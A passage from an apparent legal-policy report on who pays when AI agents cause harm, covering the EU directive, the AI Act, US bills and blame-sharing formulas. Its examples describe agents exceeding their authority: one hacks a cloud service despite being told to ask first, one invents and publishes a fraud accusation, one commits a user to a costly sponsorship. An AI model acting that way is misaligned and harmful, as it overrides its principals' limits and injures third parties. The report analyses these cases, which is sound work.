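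Companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. None can reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a third party contributed to the damage or by citing a contract term. A manufacturer may, however, agree to waive its right to repayment from a small software supplier.

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a model for free is exempt, but a company that gives its model away to attract paying customers may not be, because under the directive supply can be commercial even when it is free of charge. If a manufacturer builds the hobbyist's model into a product, the manufacturer is liable for the model's defects.

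Companies also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge while the product was under their control. This could matter a great deal for AI, because developers often find a model's failures only after people start using it. Member states may keep existing laws that exclude this defence, or exclude it for particular kinds of product.

### When a fine-tuner becomes the provider

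The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems but does not itself compensate victims. Most of its duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, normally the company that developed the system. Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider if it:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

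For example, a company that turns a general chatbot into a tool for deciding who gets a loan would become the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider would no longer have a provider's responsibilities for that system, but would have to provide information and technical help unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Debt collection is not a listed use, so the fine-tuner in the four-party example would probably not become a high-risk provider.

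Separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. European Commission guidelines suggest that a fine-tuner becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few fine-tuners come close to that. The threshold is also a poor measure of danger, because a small amount of retraining can remove a model's safeguards.

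The AI Act can still affect compensation. If a company breaches one of the Act's mandatory safety requirements, a victim may be able to use the breach to trigger the directive's presumption of defect.

### Two American proposals

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model product liability bill for states to adopt. A bipartisan group in the US Congress has released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which, like the model bill, is not law.

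The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* covers models that could cause death, serious injury or major disruption if they ran without human control. It would treat such a model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. The bill would bar the autonomy defence, as AB 316 does, and would also bar the argument that a model acted unexpectedly. Developers, distributors and deployers whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm would be jointly and severally liable. When dividing the loss among them, courts would consider how much each party contributed to the harm and the defect, what it could have known about the model, and how close it was to the harm.

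The model bill is stricter than the directive towards the original developer. The developer would remain responsible after routine fine-tuning, and after any modification that it should have known its release would make possible. An open-weight developer could rarely claim that it had no reason to expect a modification, since it releases the weights partly so that others can modify them. The bill would also void contracts that make downstream companies cover the developer's liability. Developers would have to keep required records for six years, and courts could assume that any missing records would have counted against the developer.

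A companion bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make developers liable for catastrophic harm without proof of negligence or even a defect.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the act would include safety rules, incident reporting and civil penalties, and would let states adopt stronger protections. Civil penalties do not usually compensate victims, but the later discussion draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

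That would address harms like the attack on Hugging Face more directly than AB 316 does, because nobody would have to show that the developer wanted or expected the attack. It would concentrate liability on the developer, whereas the Future of Life Institute's bill would spread it along the supply chain. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes a third plan, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

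### What Singapore and the UK have concluded so far

Legal experts in Singapore and the UK have been more willing to rely on existing law. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority brought together more than 20 lawyers, academics and officials, whose discussions appear in its *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026). Most thought contract and negligence law could handle many cases, but they expected victims to struggle with the cost and complexity of proving their claims.

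They tested this with a hypothetical in which Alice tells her agent to book a popular class when registration opens at midnight. The cloud service that stores her payment details is down, so the agent hacks into it, exposing other customers' documents. Alice has told the agent to ask before doing anything important. The agent's written reasoning shows that it considered asking her but decided she was asleep and the class might fill up.

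The group thought a negligence claim could fail because everyone involved might have taken reasonable care. One alternative they discussed was to make the developer, system provider and deployer strictly liable, so that a victim could claim from any of them. A court would later divide the loss, perhaps according to what each had controlled. To speed up compensation, the law could name one company to pay first.

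Some members worried that this would expose companies to unlimited claims, make users less careful, and treat companies that tested their agents like those that did not. Others replied that even a careful company chooses to release a system it knows is unpredictable. Possible compromises included capping damages, covering only high-risk uses, or limiting liability to companies within one or two steps of the harm. The paper makes no recommendation.

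The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges, lawyers and academics, published its final statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues), on 7 July 2026. The statement covers harms that nobody caused deliberately, and it does not bind courts.

The final version discusses harms with several contributors and gives the example of two waste plants, one of which uses AI (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, *New tech, old law*, 2026). Both carelessly discharge the same amount of waste into a river, and together they push pollution above a threshold. English courts may hold each plant liable for materially contributing to the damage, even if neither plant's waste was necessary or sufficient to cause it.

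This rule may be unnecessary with two plants, because the river might have stayed below the threshold if either had stopped. It matters more with three plants, any two of which would cause the harm, because each could truthfully say that the river would have been polluted without its discharge. In the four-party example, the agent needed a model, persistence, a way to publish and a task, so the ordinary test may be enough unless someone can show that another supplier would have provided the missing part.

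The UK statement is more cautious about suppliers far from the harm. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the statement's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for autonomous harm, unless that kind of act was unforeseeable. But a company is unlikely to be liable for someone else's misuse of its AI unless the system was obviously dangerous or the company failed to stop misuse it should have prevented. The more general the system's purpose, the harder it is to establish liability.

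The statement also addresses defamation. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that a person is a publisher if they "participated in, or authorised" the publication. In the four-party example, the user gave the agent a way to publish but did not review the post. The tool provider could remove the post after a complaint, which might support a claim against it. The open-weight developer could neither review the post nor remove it.

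### Agents that choose other companies' agents

These rules are easiest to apply when a court can identify the system that caused the harm and the companies that supplied it. In a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Anita Srinivasan argues that agents increasingly make this difficult. One company's agent can delegate parts of a task to agents from other companies. It chooses them while it is running, so no person selects the combination.

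In a harder version of the four-party example, the user's agent, from company X, asks company Y's agent to research the debtor. Y's agent finds an old online comment that alleges fraud and marks it as unverified. X's agent drops that warning and sends the allegation to company Z's agent, which turns it into a post.

Srinivasan argues that existing doctrines do not easily fit such a chain. Component-part law assumes a manufacturer knows what goes into its product, but X may never have heard of Y or Z. An employer can be liable for work it authorised, but nobody authorised these handoffs. A court could treat the companies as joint wrongdoers, but the victim would need to know what each agent contributed, and agents often leave no usable record.

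Srinivasan also says that AB 316 does not settle which of the three companies loses the autonomy defence. Its wording probably covers all three, because each developed an AI system that allegedly caused the harm. The more serious gap is that X can still blame Y or Z, since evidence of another company's fault is admissible and the victim may be unable to rebut it without records.

The directive may work better here. It lets courts consider how a product was likely to interact with others, and it covers components that are connected to a product but not built into it, provided the manufacturer authorised or consented to the connection. A company that designs its agent to find and use other agents has arguably consented to those connections in general, even if it never approved Y or Z. If courts required consent to each connection, a manufacturer could reduce its liability by leaving the choice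 to its agent.

### Handoff logs, agent identity and a presumption

Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log of every handoff between agents, recording which agent acted, who developed it, what instructions it received and what it produced. In the example, the log would show that Y's agent marked the allegation as unverified and that X's agent removed the warning, which would be strong evidence against X. Without the log, each company could blame the other two.

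A log is less helpful when every agent changes the message slightly. If Y's agent writes "possible fraud", X's writes "suspected fraud" and Z's writes "fraud", the log shows each change but not each company's share of the blame. It may also contain private information about the debtor and the user. Those objections support limits on who can read the logs and how long companies keep them, but they are weak reasons not to keep logs at all.

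Srinivasan also wants every agent to have a verifiable identity linked to its developer. The US standards agency NIST has begun work on agent identity, and companies have developed common protocols for communication between agents. An identity requirement would work best if services refused to deal with unidentified agents. The identity should also be linked to whoever runs the agent, since Shambaugh could not have learned who was operating MJ Rathbun from knowing who developed OpenClaw. However, people with good reasons for anonymity would lose some of it.

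Lawmakers could also presume that the developer of the orchestrating agent, which delegates work to the other agents, is primarily responsible. The victim would then know which company to sue, and the developer would have a reason to test other companies' agents or restrict which ones its own could use. If the developer could rebut the presumption with a log, it would also have a reason to keep one.

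But the orchestrating agent is not always obvious. If Y's agent had recruited two more agents, it would have been both a specialist and an orchestrator. The developer may also have little control over an agent that another business configured and runs. The presumption would be fairer if it applied to the company that controls which agents the orchestrator can use, whether or not that company developed the orchestrator.

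A successful rebuttal could still leave the victim with nothing if the log shows that an insolvent company was responsible. The Singapore group's idea of making one company pay first would avoid that problem, but that company would bear the risk that the others cannot repay it. Of these proposals, logging has the strongest case because courts need a reliable record however they divide the loss.

### Applying AB 316 and the directive to the four-party example

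In the original example, with a single agent, AB 316 would help the debtor only by removing a defense. The debtor would still need to prove defamation, negligence or another wrong, and each party could present evidence against the others. Since California generally makes wrongdoers jointly liable for financial losses, that evidence may affect how the parties split the $100,000 among themselves more than how much the debtor can collect.

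The directive would not help this debtor. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and loss of non-professional data. It does not cover a damaged reputation or lost business on their own, and companies cannot claim under it.

The result changes if the debtor is a person in the EU who develops a medically recognised depressive illness because of the post. The table assumes that the fine-tuner sells its model commercially and that all the relevant products reached the market after the directive took effect.

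| Party | AB 316 | The directive, if the debtor becomes ill |
|---|---|---|
| User | Cannot blame the agent's autonomy | Not covered as a user, but may be liable under national law |
| Fine-tuner | Cannot blame the agent's autonomy | Probably liable if the model is defective |
| Developer | Cannot blame the agent's autonomy | Uncertain |
| Tool provider | May fall outside the ban | Liable only if its own service is defective |

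AB 316 may not cover the tool provider, because the provider neither developed nor modified the model, and a court might not count accepting an agent's post as using AI.

The fine-tuner is the easiest party to hold liable under the directive. It is a manufacturer because it sells the persistent model as its own product, and inventing a fraud allegation while collecting an ordinary debt looks like an obvious malfunction. The fine-tuner would be liable in full to the debtor even though the user's lack of supervision contributed to the harm.

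The developer's position depends partly on whether it released the model commercially. If it did, it would normally argue that the defect appeared only after the release. But this defence is unavailable if the defect came from a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control, including one it consented to. An open-weight licence allows anyone to modify the model, so a claimant could argue that the developer had consented to the modification that caused the defect.

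A general licence probably should not count as consent to every modification, because an open-weight developer would then be responsible for changes it had never seen and could not stop. A court could reasonably require consent to the particular modification, or to that kind of modification. But the law's wording does not settle this, so developers who release open weights in Europe have reason to worry.

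### Compensation and the burden on remote suppliers

The case for liability without intent is strongest from the victim's point of view. The company usually holds the evidence of what it knew, and in Alice's case there may have been no carelessness to find. The Future of Life Institute adds that strict liability encourages developers to make models safe before releasing them. Developers can also spread the cost of accidents across many customers, which a debtor who loses a business cannot do.

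The objection is that a supplier may have to pay for harm it could neither predict nor prevent. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, argue that putting the whole regulatory burden on one party would make it answerable for matters outside its knowledge and control. They would keep the user primarily responsible but take more account of what others in the chain contributed. Their argument is about regulation, but it applies about as strongly to compensation.

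Liability could deter a useful service. Suppose the tool provider earns 10 cents from each post, and one post in a million causes a $100,000 loss, which averages 10 cents per post. A provider liable for a 10% share would pay 1 cent per post, but one liable for the full loss would spend all its revenue on compensation. It might then close the service, even though users value it at several dollars a post, because it would be paying for everyone's contribution to the loss while receiving only a small part of the benefit.

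This is a better argument for dividing the loss than for leaving victims unpaid. The directive protects victims by letting them claim the full amount from one company, and leaves the companies to settle their shares afterwards. This order is sensible if the other companies can be found and can pay. If they can't, remote suppliers still have reason to fear joint liability, as the tool provider would if the user were bankrupt.

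## Proposals for dividing intent and blame among contributors

A company that pays a victim's whole loss still has to settle with the other contributors. The fault shares in the four-party example, from 40% for the user down to 10% for the tool provider, were assumptions. Scholars have looked for a better basis for choosing the shares. Some trace a harm to the human intentions behind an AI system, some rely on standards of care instead, and some have written formulas for blame.

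### Hilbert's layers of intent

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that an AI system's output combines the intentions of everyone who shaped it. Somebody chose what the system should optimise, and others chose its training data, safeguards and task. The paper sorts these choices into five layers. Hilbert has given expert testimony in litigation over AI and social media algorithms.

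| Layer | What people decide | Who decides in the four-party example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | What training rewards | Developer, then fine-tuner |
| 1. Training and alignment | The data and feedback that shape behaviour | Developer, then fine-tuner |
| 2. Deployment | The application, audience and safeguards | User and tool provider |
| 3. Use | The task and instructions | User |
| 4. Duty of care | Whether to watch for harm and correct it | User, and perhaps tool provider |

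For each party, a court would then decide attribution, meaning whether the choice was that party's own conduct and under what description it was intentional. Next it would decide causation, meaning whether the choice helped cause the harm and whether harm of that kind was foreseeable. It would use those answers to apportion the loss, holding the parties jointly and severally liable where nobody can separate their contributions.

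The first two questions are fairly easy to answer for the fine-tuner, because it chose to make the model persistent and improper pressure was arguably a foreseeable result. The third is harder. Hilbert says a party's share should reflect how much its intent shaped the harmful output but offers no way to measure this, so a jury would still have to choose the number.

### Whether intending a design means intending the harm

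Hilbert uses dice to explain the different degrees of intent. A manufacturer that makes a die with only one side knows which face will land up, so it intends that result. A manufacturer that makes a fair six-sided die intends the range of possible results but not any particular roll. If rolling the same number five times in a row causes damage, a clear warning might be enough to shift responsibility from the manufacturer to the person rolling. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with a huge number of sides, whose odds depend on the developer's choices.

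The chance that five rolls of a fair die all match is 1 in 1,296, or about 0.08%. Hilbert's figure of 0.01% is roughly the chance of rolling one chosen number five times. The manufacturer intended the die to have six sides, but it did not want a streak and gains nothing from one. It may be at fault because it could have calculated the odds and warned people. As Hilbert accepts, that makes it reckless or negligent about the harm. Tracing intentions therefore helps a court find the people whose choices it should examine, but whether they were at fault depends mostly on what they could have foreseen.

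Hilbert also relies on Anscombe's view that people intend the means they use to achieve their ends. This argument is persuasive when a user tells an agent to accuse a debtor of fraud, but much less so when the user asked for payment and the agent came up with the accusation itself.

Hilbert holds that the chain of intent would break only if a system replaced its objectives with ones that did not derive from any human. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, also traces a model's judgement to the people who supplied its data, ranked its outputs and wrote its guiding principles, but adds that training transforms their contributions and sometimes produces behaviour none of them anticipated. An unbroken chain of human choices can therefore lead to a result that nobody in the chain intended.

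Scale makes the question harder. If 100,000 people each roll the die five times, the manufacturer should expect about 77 streaks and can be practically certain of at least one, which looks like knowledge. Airlines, hospitals and ambulance services can also be practically certain that they will eventually kill somebody. Helmreich and Pritchard call such organisations "aggregative agents" and argue that this certainty does not make them negligent. A developer with a billion users is in a similar position. Whether it is at fault depends more on the value of the service and the precautions it could have taken than on its certainty that someone will be hurt.

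Jurors may judge intent differently. Mueller et al., in *When Does Knowledge Become Intent*, asked people about employers whose workers were injured. Participants tended to call the harm intentional even when the employer knew only of a low risk, and whether the employer knew who would be hurt made no difference. Few called it intentional when the employer did not know how the injury would occur. A jury might therefore be more likely to find intent in a fine-tuner that had seen false accusations in its own test results than in a developer that had no idea how its model would cause harm.

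### Pooled funds

When nobody can prove the contributors' shares, Hilbert suggests borrowing from three American schemes. Under the Superfund law on polluted land, a company that wants to pay only its share of the clean-up has to prove what that share is. A tax on every vaccine dose pays for a compensation fund, and certain injuries are presumed to come from the vaccine unless there is evidence to the contrary. All nuclear operators must contribute to a common insurance pool.

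The vaccine fund is the most useful model for the four-party example because it can pay people without settling what caused their injury. About 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. A tool provider that earns 10 cents a post cannot afford to be solely responsible for losses averaging 10 cents a post. A levy divided equally among the four parties would cost it 2.5 cents a post, plus a share of administrative costs.

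A flat levy has a serious drawback, since a fine-tuner that tests its model thoroughly pays as much as one that never tests. The fund could charge more for models that cause more claims, but it would need to know which model caused each loss, and a lack of that information is one of the main reasons for having a fund. It might instead base the levy on safety tests. Hilbert sensibly presents pooled funds as a complement to fault-based claims, because a fund could pay the debtor promptly and then sue any contributor it could show was careless.

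### Bratman's conditions and the interaction log

Yao looks for evidence of intent in the interaction log, the record of what a user asked for and what the agent then did. The method borrows from Michael Bratman's account of what it takes for people to act together. Yao gives five conditions:

1. **Shared intention.** Each person intends that they do the activity together.
2. **Interlocking plans.** Each intends to reach the goal partly by way of what the other does.
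3. **Mutual responsiveness.** Each adjusts to what the other is doing.
4. **Commitment.** Each keeps going as long as the other does.
5. **Common knowledge.** Each knows that the other conditions hold, and knows that the other knows it.

Hoffman (2003) points out in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* that Bratman's original list also included a commitment to support one another. Yao uses these conditions to find where apparent cooperation between a user and an AI agent went wrong, without claiming that an agent can meet any of them.

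Yao's example is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay, and after the organisers threatened to bar him, he spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The agent was pursuing his goal, but he had never planned to buy a sponsorship.

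To classify a harmful step like this, Yao would have a court put four questions to the log:

- Did a person set an overall objective?
- Do the agent's recorded subgoals and actions connect that objective to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's stated capabilities and permissions?
- Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as one that affected a third party or had legal consequences, without asking for confirmation?

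If the harmful step was a means to the user's objective, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor. Someone who hires a contractor is generally not liable for methods they did not control, so liability would tend to move to the company that gave the agent such dangerous freedom. If the agent pursued its own aim instead, Yao compares it to an employee who abandons the job for private purposes. The user would not be liable, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design. When a person uses AI as a simple tool, ordinary product liability applies.

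In the four-party example, the false accusation was probably meant to pressure the debtor, which connects it to the user's objective, and the agent published it without asking. Yao would therefore treat the accusation as a contractor's choice of method. The user could still bear some fault for giving the agent so much freedom, as in Yao's analysis of the Shambaugh incident.

Small differences in the log could change this result. If the agent had written "accuse the debtor so that he pays", the accusation would be a means to the user's goal. If it had written "warn other businesses about this debtor", a court might find that the agent had a new aim and release the user from liability altogether. The user did the same thing in both cases, so an agent's notes are an uncertain basis for moving a $100,000 loss from one party to another.

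### What the log can show about parties who never interacted

Bratman's conditions help little in dividing a loss among the developer, fine-tuner, tool provider and user, because the four parties meet none of them. The parties have no joint activity in mind. The developer expects others to build on its model, but its plans do not depend on this user recovering this invoice. The tool provider's software responds automatically to the agent's requests, and nobody at the company adjusts to what the user is trying to do. The developer may have moved on to other work a year earlier, and the parties have no shared plan to know about.

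A court that finds the four are not partners still needs a way to compare their separate contributions. It may be able to establish from the log that the agent published without confirmation, but it is unlikely to learn there whether the fine-tuner had seen false accusations in testing or why the tool provider never added a check. It would need each company's test results and internal messages for that. In the case of the Davos agent, Yao says the developer, tool provider or deployer may be liable, but leaves open how to divide liability among them.

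The method is more useful for deciding what companies should build. Yao proposes that agents should have to describe a high-risk act and get approval before carrying it out, and that companies should keep records that nobody can alter without being detected. In the example, a request for approval would have shown the user the accusation before it reached the debtor's customers.

### Objective standards for agents without intentions

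Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, think it is a mistake to search for an AI system's intention, since current systems do not have intentions in the way people do. If liability depended on finding one, people could avoid liability by handing a task to a machine. They propose that the law could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Alternatively, the law could require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use the program where a rule would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human. Stricter duties would stay as they are, so a company that used AI to manage a client's money would still owe the client the highest standard of care.

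In defamation cases, this approach gives each company a duty that depends on its role. Companies that train the original model, fine-tune it or offer it to the public would each have to take reasonable steps to reduce false accusations, through their choice of data, testing, filters and warnings. Users would have to take care over what they ask for and publish. A user who sets out to produce damaging claims about a public figure, whether or not they are true, would count as acting with actual malice, which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is.

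Ayres and Balkin explain that the law sometimes considers a defendant's state of mind in order to protect people's liberty. A public figure who sues for defamation must prove actual malice because people might otherwise keep quiet about matters of public interest for fear of being sued. For much the same reason, the Supreme Court in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) required proof of a culpable state of mind in a prosecution for online threats. A program has no liberty to protect and cannot be scared out of speaking, so Ayres and Balkin see no need to give it the same protection.

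Fear of liability can still affect what a program writes, because the people who would pay the damages control its output. Suppose a newspaper reporter and a chatbot both repeat an allegation against a senator that turns out to be false. The newspaper is liable only if it published with actual malice, while the chatbot's developer is liable if it was careless. The developer may respond by making the chatbot refuse to discuss allegations against politicians, including true ones. Ayres and Balkin reply that the public's interest in receiving information does not normally give speech more protection than the speaker's own rights would. Their reply does not fully answer the concern, because the developer would have less protection than a human speaker.

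Objective standards also remove some moral distinctions. A fine-tuner that trained its model to defame people and one that forgot to test its model would both have failed to take reasonable care. A court could still give the first a larger share of the loss or add punitive damages, but it would have to examine that fine-tuner's actual state of mind. The proposal is much harder to accept in criminal law, where it could make a careless supplier guilty of an offence that Parliament or Congress had reserved for people who meant to commit it.

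Ayres and Balkin's proposal would change less than it seems for the debtor in the four-party example, because the debtor is a private person and most American states already let private people sue for defamation on proof of negligence. It would matter more to a photographer whose claim against a supplier fails because *Cox v. Sony* requires intent, although courts could not apply it to such claims while *Cox* stands.

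Other scholars would keep intention and apply it to the machine. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) cites experiments in which AI agents kept pursuing goals and developed strategies nobody had given them. It proposes factors for deciding when an agent's conduct should count as intentional under a particular legal rule, without making the agent a legal person. This could help the debtor if a rule required an intentional falsehood, because the agent's own conduct might satisfy it. A court would still have to decide which of the four parties should answer for that intention, though none of them shared it.

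### The degree of responsibility

Computer scientists have tried to put numbers on these judgements. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, share Thompson's view that an act can be a cause of an outcome that would have happened anyway. They define an act's degree of responsibility as:

```
                              1
degree of responsibility = -------
                            k + 1
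```

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this act. If the act was not a cause, its degree of responsibility is zero.

Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. For any one voter's choice to be decisive, five others would have to change their votes, making the result 6–5. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every vote for the winner is already decisive, so k is 0 and each of those six voters has a degree of responsibility of 1.

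A court could not use these figures directly to divide a loss, because they do not add up to 1. The six winning voters have a combined responsibility of 6, and the eleven voters have a combined responsibility of 11/6. The figures also take little account of the size of each party's contribution. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes two voters who support the same winner, one of whom controls a large bloc of votes that can be split. If that voter controls 1,000 votes and the other controls one, the second voter still has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because one change, an even split of the bloc, would make the single vote decisive.

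Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, to allow for uncertainty. A person's degree of blame is the average of their degree of responsibility across the situations they thought possible, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. In a firing squad of ten, one rifle has live bullets and the rest have blanks, and nobody knows which rifle is live. The shooter with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

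A court can also assign blame based on the beliefs a person ought to have had. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's side effects is blameless if judged by their actual beliefs, but may bear a great deal of blame if the warnings were in the medical literature. If a fine-tuner never tested its model, its blame would depend almost entirely on what the court decided a test would have revealed.

### A formal test of intention

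Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, offer a test for what someone was trying to achieve. Roughly, a person intends an outcome if they would not have acted as they did had the act made no difference to that outcome. In simplified form, a person who does act *a* intends to affect a set of outcomes O if:

```
V(a)  ≤  the highest V(a', O) among the alternatives considered
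```

V(*a*) is the expected value of the act to that person, which is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. V(*a'*, O) is the expected value of an alternative act *a'* if the outcomes in O happened exactly as they would have under *a*. The set O must contain only outcomes that are necessary for the condition to hold.

Suppose the fine-tuner spends $10,000 to make its model persistent and earns an extra $50,000 because the model collects more debts. The fine-tuner does not care whether the model makes false accusations. Training the model is worth $40,000 to the fine-tuner, and doing nothing is worth $0.

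| What would happen anyway | Value of doing nothing | Value of training | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model collects more debts | $50,000 | $40,000 | Yes |
| The model makes false accusations | $0 | $40,000 | No |

The fine-tuner would not spend its $10,000 on training if the model were going to collect more debts anyway. It would train the model whether or not the accusations were going to happen anyway, so the accusations are a side effect. The result would be different if customers had paid the $50,000 to have the model accuse debtors in public. The fine-tuner would then have no reason to train the model if the accusations were going to happen anyway, so it would intend them.

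The test counts only purpose as intent, so it is narrower than the law. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine Louis, who plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus and also kills Rufus's lunch companion, Sibella. On their definition, Louis did not intend her death, because he would have planted the bomb even if it had not affected her. But the American tort rule that Ayres and Balkin quote treats a person who knows that a result is substantially certain as having wanted it, so Louis would have intended to harm Sibella too. Courts also rarely know how much an outcome was worth to a defendant, although sales figures and marketing plans may give them some idea.

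### Dividing a group's blame

Blame based on what one person could have changed can disappear when many people do the same thing. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if ten or more fishermen overfish. Each fisherman correctly expects at least ten others to overfish and concludes that his own catch makes almost no difference. By this measure, each has almost no blame for the loss of the fish, though together they could have prevented it.

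Friedenberg and Halpern therefore begin with the blame of a group, S, which may have one member or several:

```
g(S) = d x (N - e) / N
```

g(S) is the group's blame. The letter d stands for how much less likely the harm would have been if the group had coordinated on an alternative, and e for the extra cost of doing so, or zero if there was none. N sets the importance of cost. It must be larger than any of the costs involved, and the larger it is, the less cost matters. If the group had several alternatives, the one that gives the highest g(S) counts. Fishermen who could easily have agreed on a limit have a lot of blame as a group, while fishermen with no common language have very little.

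To divide the blame of the whole group, Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value, which economists developed for sharing the gains from cooperation. Imagine the contributors joining a group one at a time. Each contributor's share is the amount by which the group's blame rises when they join, averaged over every possible order:

```
share of j = the sum, over every group S that includes j, of

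             (s - 1)! x (n - s)!
             -------------------  x  [g(S) - g(S without j)]
                     n!
```

Here j is one contributor, s is the number of members in S, and n is the total number of contributors. An exclamation mark after a number means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to that number, so 4! is 24, and 0! is defined as 1.

The case for this formula is that it alone meets three reasonable conditions. First, the shares add up to the blame of the whole group. Second, renaming the contributors doesn't change their shares. Third, if a contributor adds at least as much to every group's blame in one scenario as in another, their share in the first is at least as large as in the second.

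### Shares in the four-party example

Suppose each party could have avoided its contribution without giving anything up, and everyone knew what would follow. Under the formulas, a group's blame is then 1 if its members could have prevented the false accusation and 0 otherwise.

If all four contributions were necessary, any one party could have prevented the harm by itself. The first party to join the group therefore raises the group's blame from 0 to 1, and later parties add nothing. Each party comes first in six of the 24 possible orders, so each gets a 25% share.

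Now suppose that the developer had also trained its model never to give up, and that this training, rather than the model's release, counts as its contribution. Either the developer's training or the fine-tuner's would have been enough to make the agent persistent, so these two could have prevented the harm only if both had acted differently. The user or the tool provider could still have prevented it alone. The user raises the group's blame in ten of the 24 orders: the six in which it joins first and the four in which it joins second, after the developer or the fine-tuner. The same is true of the tool provider. The developer raises the group's blame only in the two orders in which it joins second, just after the fine-tuner, and the fine-tuner does so only in the two in which it joins second, just after the developer.

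| | Assumed fault | Responsibility, all necessary | Share, all necessary | Responsibility, either training enough | Share, either training enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 40% | 1 | 25% | 1 | 41.7% |
| Fine-tuner | 30% | 1 | 25% | 1/2 | 8.3% |
| Developer | 20% | 1 | 25% | 1/2 | 8.3% |
| Tool provider | 10% | 1 | 25% | 1 | 41.7% |

The shares differ from the assumed fault because they measure who could have prevented the harm, regardless of how careless each party was. In the second case, the tool provider owes $41,667 of the $100,000 loss instead of $10,000. The fine-tuner's share falls by two-thirds only because the developer made the same mistake. A court should not let two companies reduce what they owe by being careless in the same way. Chockler and Halpern themselves cite the American principle that a defendant's responsibility does not decrease because another wrongdoer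 also caused the injury.

Allowing for cost brings the shares closer to a jury's. Suppose again that all four contributions were necessary, but that avoiding them would have cost the user nothing, the fine-tuner 10% of N, the developer 30% and the tool provider 60%. The parties' individual blame is then 1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the formula gives shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%.

Those costs were chosen to produce that match, so it is less impressive than it looks. If N were twice as large and the costs stayed the same, the shares would be 32.5%, 27.5%, 22.5% and 17.5%. A court cannot determine N from the facts, so the formula moves the jury's discretion from the shares to the inputs. This can still be useful, because a jury that wants to give the tool provider only 10% would have to explain why checking posts was so expensive, and the provider's accounts might show that it was not.

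There is some evidence that the Shapley value suits legal problems. Friedenberg and Halpern report that Ferey and Dehez (2016) applied it to cases in which the damage from each person's act depended on what others had done earlier, and found that the results fitted some court decisions. But Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge that courts consider how far each party departed from accepted standards of conduct, which their formula leaves out. Under that formula, a fine-tuner that ignored alarming test results and one that tested carefully would receive the same share of blame if each could have prevented the harm at the same cost.

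A more basic objection is that some blame may not divide at all. Friedenberg and Halpern discuss a 1968 argument by the philosopher David Cooper, who compared a group's responsibility to the flavour of a stew. The flavour comes from the way the ingredients combine, so nobody can say how much of it is due to any one ingredient. The false accusation also came from a combination of contributions. Cooper's argument supports joint liability to the debtor, but it gives the parties no way to divide that liability among themselves. If a court has no good evidence that one party was more careless than another, equal shares are easier to defend than precise figures from a formula.
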